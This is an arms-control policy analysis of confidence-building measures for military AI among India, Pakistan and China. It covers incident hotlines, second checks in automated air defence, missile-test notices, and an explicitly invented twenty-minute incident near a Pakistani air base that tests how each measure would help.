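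### Why software is harder to check than missiles

Inspectors can count missiles because each is in one place at a time, but an air force can copy software to a hundred radars in an afternoon. The air force could also show inspectors an approved version and run a different one. Inspectors could calculate a digital fingerprint of the approved program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Comparing fingerprints would show whether two copies are identical, but not which copy a radar runs after the inspectors leave.

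Tests also provide only limited evidence that a program is reliable. Suppose inspectors feed 1,000 recorded radar tracks into an air-defence program and it makes no mistakes. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.003. The result would therefore still be consistent with an error rate of 0.3 per cent, or about three mistakes a day in a network that examines 1,000 tracks daily. The test also provides little evidence of how the program would handle unfamiliar tracks, such as those of a new type of drone.

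Inspectors might also learn too much. If they found that a radar program ignored anything flying slower than 100 km/h, their country could build slower drones to evade it. Fujimoto and Benz compare the problem with biological weapons, which a treaty has banned since the 1970s. Governments have never agreed on a way to verify that treaty, partly because the same research serves civilian and military purposes and private companies do much of it. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to verify.

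Researchers have designed ways to check agreements on AI, but mainly agreements on the development of large models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes up to six overlapping layers of checks. Those that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes, need little preparation, while the technical ones need more research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make checking much harder. These methods would not suit a program that sorts radar tracks, which might run on a computer in a truck. Few officers in the Chinese missile force or Pakistan's nuclear command would dare to report violations.

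### What a neighbour can see

Governments can still watch how their neighbours behave. Published doctrine shows what a state has promised, and training manuals may show whether crews learn to question a machine's output. During an exercise, foreign listening posts can sometimes record how long a battery waits between locking on to a target and firing. If it always fires within a second, nobody is checking the software's output. A longer wait is weaker evidence that someone is, because the software could be programmed to delay firing.

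The best evidence comes from how a government responds to an accident. If it quickly reports the error and takes the faulty system out of service, it shows that it has some way of noticing mistakes. Pakistan probably learned more about Indian procedures from India's two-day silence after the accidental BrahMos launch than it could have from any declaration.

India and Pakistan could also share sensors instead of inspecting each other's software. In *Cooperative Technology Solutions for India-Pakistan Leveraging Structured Confidence Building Measures*, Caskey, Hollis and colleagues (2025) suggest placing sensors in Kashmir and on the Siachen Glacier. Software would flag unusual ground or air movements, and a secure link would send the results to both countries and a third party, so both armies would have the same data on a drone incursion, for example. The proposal comes from Sandia, an American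 government laboratory that would like to supply the technology, and India would probably object to an American role in Kashmir. Caskey and colleagues also warn that unreliable data could cause new misunderstandings and that both governments might see the sensors as an intrusion on their sovereignty.

### Comparing functions instead of postures

Saalman argues that talks should start from what AI does in particular systems, such as guiding a missile or predicting when a part will fail, rather than from the usual starting point of posture, a state's official policy on its nuclear forces. Official statements on AI are vague and change. China spoke of human control over "relevant weapon systems" in 2021 and over the decision to use nuclear weapons in 2024, then returned to "relevant weapon systems" in 2025. Indian AI officials often avoid the nuclear subject.

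Technical journals, company reports and the press describe AI functions in comparable detail for China, India and the United States. Saalman calls this "symmetric transparency". Indian and Chinese experts could, for example, discuss software that predicts a missile's course. Each side could say whether a person reviews the prediction before it reaches a commander, without revealing how many missiles it has or when it would launch them.

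This is a good way to prepare questions, but it would not prove that anyone was following a rule. Companies exaggerate, and a function advertised in a brochure may never enter service. Saalman's survey also leaves out Pakistan, which publishes the least, so a three-way comparison would start with little information on Pakistan.

### A statement on human control and a shared glossary

Sahar Khan proposes that India and Pakistan publicly reaffirm that people will keep control of nuclear launches. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, would extend such a declaration to all nuclear-armed states. China would lose almost nothing, since it already made this promise with the United States in 2024. India would have to be more explicit than it has been. One of its diplomats told the UN in 2025 that humans would make decisions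 on nuclear use, but Saalman finds that India has largely avoided nuclear commitments on AI. Pakistan would be making its first specific promise about its own command system. But it could keep that promise and still give military units the ability to launch early in a crisis, because human officers in those units would decide whether to launch.

Other governments could not check whether the states that issued the statement kept to it. Su and colleagues cite experts who say that such promises offer "little more than an illusion of safety" unless they come with benchmarks. Some officials from states without nuclear weapons also worry that praising human control makes a human decision to use these weapons seem legitimate.

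A ban on autonomous nuclear weapons would go further. Su and colleagues say that it might have to cover every weapon that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, because a state could otherwise claim that its weapon was conventional. All three countries would then have to give up much more, since they would be limiting autonomy in conventional forces that they are now modernising.

Zahir Kazmi, an adviser to the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, has suggested a South Asian code of conduct on military AI. According to CISS's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, the record of an Islamabad conference in April 2025, the code could include human oversight, voluntary openness and a ban on deploying fully autonomous systems in "crisis zones". India would immediately ask whether Kashmir counted as a crisis zone. The proposal is still notable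 because of Kazmi's position.

At the same conference, He Miao, a researcher at the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, recommended starting with measures that involve few secrets, and called the P5 glossary of nuclear terms a model. A glossary would mostly take diplomats' time. It would need to define NC3. Su and colleagues note that in China the term refers mainly to software and applications, while the American definition also includes the infrastructure for detecting attacks and directing forces. If India used the broader meaning, it might think a promise about NC3 protected its early-warning radars when China did not think so. Anyone could check later statements against the agreed definitions, but could not check what happens inside a command centre.

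### A channel for drone and AI incidents

In May 2025 India and Pakistan used armed drones across their border for the first time, according to Crisis Group (2025). Sahar Khan proposes a dedicated channel between the two countries for drone incidents, with agreed procedures for identifying who sent a drone and for de-escalating. She argues that ordinary hotlines rely on people having time to find out what happened. South Asian Voices proposes using the existing military hotlines instead. Su and colleagues think hotlines for AI-related operations could be particularly relevant to India and Pakistan.

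The existing hotline between the Indian and Pakistani armies is the better place to start, because its staff already use it every week. India TV (2026) reported that in January 2026 India used talks between the armies' operations chiefs to warn Pakistan about drones over Jammu and Kashmir. The armies could add an air force officer at each end and a short form for recording whether a drone or other object is armed, whether anyone still controls it and whether more are coming. India and China could use the same form between their border commanders.

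This would cost little money, but a government would sometimes have to admit an embarrassing fault or reveal that it had been flying a drone near the border. Daily test messages would show whether the channel worked. The other side could check some answers against its own radar data, but it couldn't check a claim about what had gone wrong in the software.

A quick message might still not be enough. Fujimoto and Benz cite the AI researcher Chris Meserole, who warns that a crisis would be very hard to calm after an AI accident that looked like an attack, partly because engineers might be unable to promise that the failure would not happen again. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that governments should agree on how to communicate before they deploy autonomous weapons. All three countries are already adopting such weapons.

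Governments could also exchange reports after accidents. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes this idea from a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley. The participants could not agree on which events should count as incidents. India, Pakistan and China could begin with two obvious cases: a drone or missile that crosses a border by mistake, and a weapon that fires because software has misidentified something.

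### A second check before automated air defence fires more widely

Sahar Khan also proposes a "pause-and-verify" rule. When an alert is ambiguous, an automated air-defence system would need a second confirmation before attacking additional targets. The crew could still shoot at an approaching drone, but the software could not on its own extend the attack to an aircraft across the border.

The delay from such a check would hurt Pakistan and India most along their shared border, where there is little time to respond. A cruise missile flying at 870 km/h covers about 7 km during a 30-second check. An enemy might also deliberately create ambiguous alerts to slow the defence. The delay would matter less to China and India in the Himalayas, where fewer targets are close to their disputed border.

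The second check has to come from someone willing to contradict the machine, because a second officer who looks at the same screen and defers to the same software would add nothing. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after its Aegis combat system misidentified the aircraft. Shoker and colleagues report that the commander of a nearby American ship had correctly judged it to be civilian but kept quiet because he trusted Aegis more than his own judgment.

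South Asian Voices proposes a similar rule for attacks, requiring operators to compare several sources before hitting anything that might have a nuclear role. It also recommends that armies delete old targeting data. An American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed nearly 170 civilians, reportedly relied on outdated information.

Neighbours could not see most of these checks and would have to judge whether they were being used from how batteries operated. But each government could benefit from adopting them even if no other government did.

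### A promise to keep cyber attacks away from nuclear command

Sahar Khan suggests that India and Pakistan could informally agree not to use cyber operations against infrastructure close to their nuclear command systems. Feroz Hassan Khan favors a wider agreement covering both nuclear and conventional command systems, which unofficial experts would work on first. The promise should cover networks that carry both nuclear and conventional messages.

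Pakistan might gain the most, because it fears that India could cut off its commanders at the start of a war. India and China would have to give up, or at least limit, a way of disabling enemy air defences and gathering intelligence. China would also want to know whether India might pass information to the United States, which would not be bound by the promise.

Such a promise would be very hard to check. The victim might not notice an intrusion for months, and might then be unable to tell whether it came from India or from a third party posing as India. The governments could not safely publish a list of protected networks. They could make the promise in general terms and agree to ask about suspicious intrusions before responding, but they would have to accept that some violations would go unnoticed.

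### Notice of cruise missile tests and large drone exercises

Feroz Hassan Khan has drafted a model agreement under which India and Pakistan would announce "any planned missiles launches" and not test missiles in each other's direction. This would cover cruise missiles, which the 2005 agreement left out. The governments could also agree to announce drone exercises above a certain size near the border, since their 1991 agreement on exercises does not mention drones.

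The gap matters more as navies deploy cruise missiles at sea. Shrikhande (2026), in *Naval Competition in South Asia and the Limits of Confidence Building Measures*, expects Pakistan to put nuclear cruise missiles on some or all of eight Chinese-designed submarines. He worries about submarines that carry both nuclear and conventional missiles. Notice of a test would make India less likely to mistake it for an attack, though India still would not know which kind of missile was on board.

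Advance notice of missile tests would let each side point its sensors at the other's tests and learn how the missiles fly. India already accepts this risk when it warns ships and aircraft about long-range tests. China exchanges launch notices with Russia, but it would have to decide whether a similar arrangement with India implied any recognition of India's nuclear status.

A neighbour could check notices of missile tests more reliably than most of the other measures. Its radars would probably detect an unannounced test near the border, though they could miss a low-flying missile deep inside the other country. Small drones are harder to detect and in constant use, so a rule requiring notice of drone flights would need a clear threshold, such as 50 drones within 50 km of the border, and an army could avoid giving notice by staying just below it.

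### Regional risk-reduction centres

Feroz Hassan Khan proposes centres in Beijing, New Delhi and Islamabad that would work in two pairs, India with China and India with Pakistan. Staff would send notices and questions on agreed forms, keep a log and meet once or twice a year to review compliance. His model agreement also takes from the 1971 US-Soviet agreement a duty to report unidentified objects detected by warning systems and signs of interference with those systems.

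The centres' main benefit would be routine contact, as with the US-Soviet centres. He would leave crisis management to politicians, diplomats and, to some extent, the army hotline.

India would have to staff two links, and China would have to accept a permanent office for exchanging military notices with India. Pakistan would probably agree most readily. Each centre could easily check whether the others sent their notices on time and answered questions, though the contents of the notices might be harder to check. The centres would have little to do until the governments agreed on more notices to send.

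### Twenty minutes near an air base

The following invented incident takes place at night during a tense week, when neither India nor Pakistan intends to attack. A Pakistani air base 30 km from the border has conventional aircraft and some that can carry nuclear weapons. An air-defence battery is next to the base.

| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Twelve unarmed Indian surveillance drones on an exercise lose their navigation signal and drift into Pakistan in a line. |
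| 1 | Software in the battery's radar reports a cruise missile two minutes from the base. |
| 2 | The operator accepts the report and the battery shoots down several drones. |
| 3 | The software identifies an Indian surveillance aircraft, still inside India, as the drones' controller. The battery fires at it automatically. |
| 4 | The missile destroys the aircraft and kills its crew. |
| 6 | The base commander fears a second wave and moves aircraft and trucks out of their shelters. |
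| 9 | An overloaded data link between the base and headquarters fails. Pakistani officers suspect Indian hackers. |
| 12 | Indian software wrongly identifies the trucks as missile launchers. |
| 18 | Two Indian cruise missiles hit the battery and damage a hangar for nuclear-capable aircraft. |
| 20 | Pakistan's leaders have to decide whether India has begun a counterforce attack. |

The drones fly at 150 km/h, about 400 metres apart, and the radar sweeps the sky every two seconds. Each drone moves 83 metres between sweeps. The software wrongly connects one drone's echo with the echo from the drone ahead on the next sweep, so the object seems to have moved 483 metres in two seconds, or about 870 km/h. It can repeat the mistake along the line of twelve drones for 22 seconds. A missile at that speed would reach the base in two minutes, while the real drones would need twelve minutes.

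If India had announced the exercise the day before, the Pakistani crew would have known that a group of drones was flying nearby, and might have doubted the alarm. The notice would not have helped if headquarters had failed to pass it on to the crew, as happened in Russia with the Norwegian rocket of 1995. The measure would also fail if India used an announced exercise to hide a real attack, after which Pakistan would probably ignore such notices for years.

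A second check would help most at minute 3. The crew could fire at the drones without firing at the aircraft, and a camera or another radar would show that the supposed missile was a line of slow drones. Nobody in India would have died. But if Pakistan had only pretended to adopt the rule, India would not find out until Pakistan shot down its aircraft.

India could report the lost drones at minute 1, but the message would have to go through headquarters and would probably reach the battery too late to save the aircraft. The channel would be more useful between minutes 4 and 12. Pakistan could say that the battery had fired by mistake, that the automatic mode was now switched off, and that the trucks were only leaving a possible target. This would give India a reason to wait, even though it would still be furious.

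India's report that the drones were unarmed could be a lie. If Pakistan stopped firing because of it, the base would be open to attack, so its crews should treat such a message as a reason to check again with another sensor, not as an order to hold fire. Pakistan could also lie by claiming that the Indian aircraft had crossed the border. India's radar records would contradict this, and the false answer might make India more willing to strike than no answer would.

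If nobody answered, India would have no new information when deciding whether to wait or retaliate. In this incident, Indian missiles hit a nuclear-capable base after 18 minutes, so a three-hour wait like the one before the ceasefire call of May 2025 would be far too long. A duty officer who could confirm receipt of a message within a minute or two would help, even before anyone senior was awake.

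At minute 9, a cyber promise from India might make Pakistani officers slightly more willing to look for an ordinary fault, but it would not reassure them much because they could not tell whether India had kept it. A risk-reduction centre could have passed on notice of the exercise beforehand and a written account of the accident in the days after it, but it would probably be too slow to help during the twenty minutes.

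The statement on human control would change nothing before minute 20, because no machine has made a nuclear decision before then. After that, it would only guarantee that a person made the decision, quite possibly based on false information. A glossary would help a little if both armies had already agreed on what "unintended engagement" meant.

### The main objections

Critics are right that a government can make a declaration without changing what it does. It may sincerely promise human control and still buy software that leaves its officers 20 seconds to think. Shoker and colleagues point out that rivals also have reasons to misdescribe their systems. Kazmi answers that non-binding rules should be "the floor, not the ceiling" of regulation. That is reasonable only if governments build on them, for example by writing the promise of human control into training manuals, so that breaking it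 would at least mean retraining crews.

Governments sometimes ignore hotlines in a crisis. After China's defence minister declined an American call in February 2023, one researcher cited by Shoker and colleagues said that Chinese officials try to avoid blame for a mistake. Another possible reason was that China's military sees such measures as a disadvantage. Giving duty officers standing permission to acknowledge a message would help with the first problem but not the second. Shrikhande calls confidence-building measures "relatively fragile guardrails" and thinks leaders' political motives have far more influence on what armies do.

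The army hotline helped to end the fighting of May 2025. Days later, Rahul Singh reported in Hindustan Times that the Indian army had announced further steps to lower alert levels under the understanding that had stopped the fighting. The hotline could be even more useful after an accident, when neither government meant to start a fight.

The objection that transparency helps the stronger side is the hardest to answer. India can afford more sensors than Pakistan, and China more than India, so each could make better use of what a weaker neighbour revealed. Shoker and colleagues observe that AI companies often share safety research while keeping secret how they make their models more capable. Armies cannot separate safety from capability so easily. If Pakistan announced that its batteries wait 30 seconds for a second check, an attacker would know how long the delay was. Pakistan could publish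 the rule but keep the length of the delay secret. It would have more reason to refuse a measure that required it to disclose where its radars are or how often they fail.

### Which measures should come first

The table ranks the measures by what they could achieve in the next year or two, given current relations. The ratings are judgements, and measures that are both feasible and valuable rank higher.

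| Rank | Measure | Feasibility | Value | What a neighbour could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drone and AI incidents on existing military channels | High | High after an accident | Whether anyone answers; some of the facts |
| 2 | Second check in automated air defence | High, since each state can act alone | High | Only how batteries behave |
| 3 | Notice of cruise missile tests and large drone exercises | Medium between India and Pakistan, lower between India and China | Medium to high | Most missile tests near the border; few small drones |
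| 4 | Statement on human control | High | Low | The wording |
| 5 | Shared glossary | Medium | Low by itself | The wording |
| 6 | Risk-reduction centres | Low for now | Medium | Whether notices arrive on time |
| 7 | No cyber interference with NC3 | Low | High if kept | Very little |

The channel comes first because it would help after almost any accident and most of the equipment already exists. The second check would prevent more harm in the invented incident, but it would give neighbours little reassurance because they could not observe it. Notice of tests would be the most useful new agreement of the seven, but it ranks third because India and Pakistan would have to negotiate it, and they have held no official nuclear talks since 2012.

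If all three governments acted together, the statement on human control would come first instead, because each could issue it from its own capital without a meeting. The cyber promise is last despite its potential value, because a government that relied on it might protect its networks less carefully and not discover the mistake until a war.
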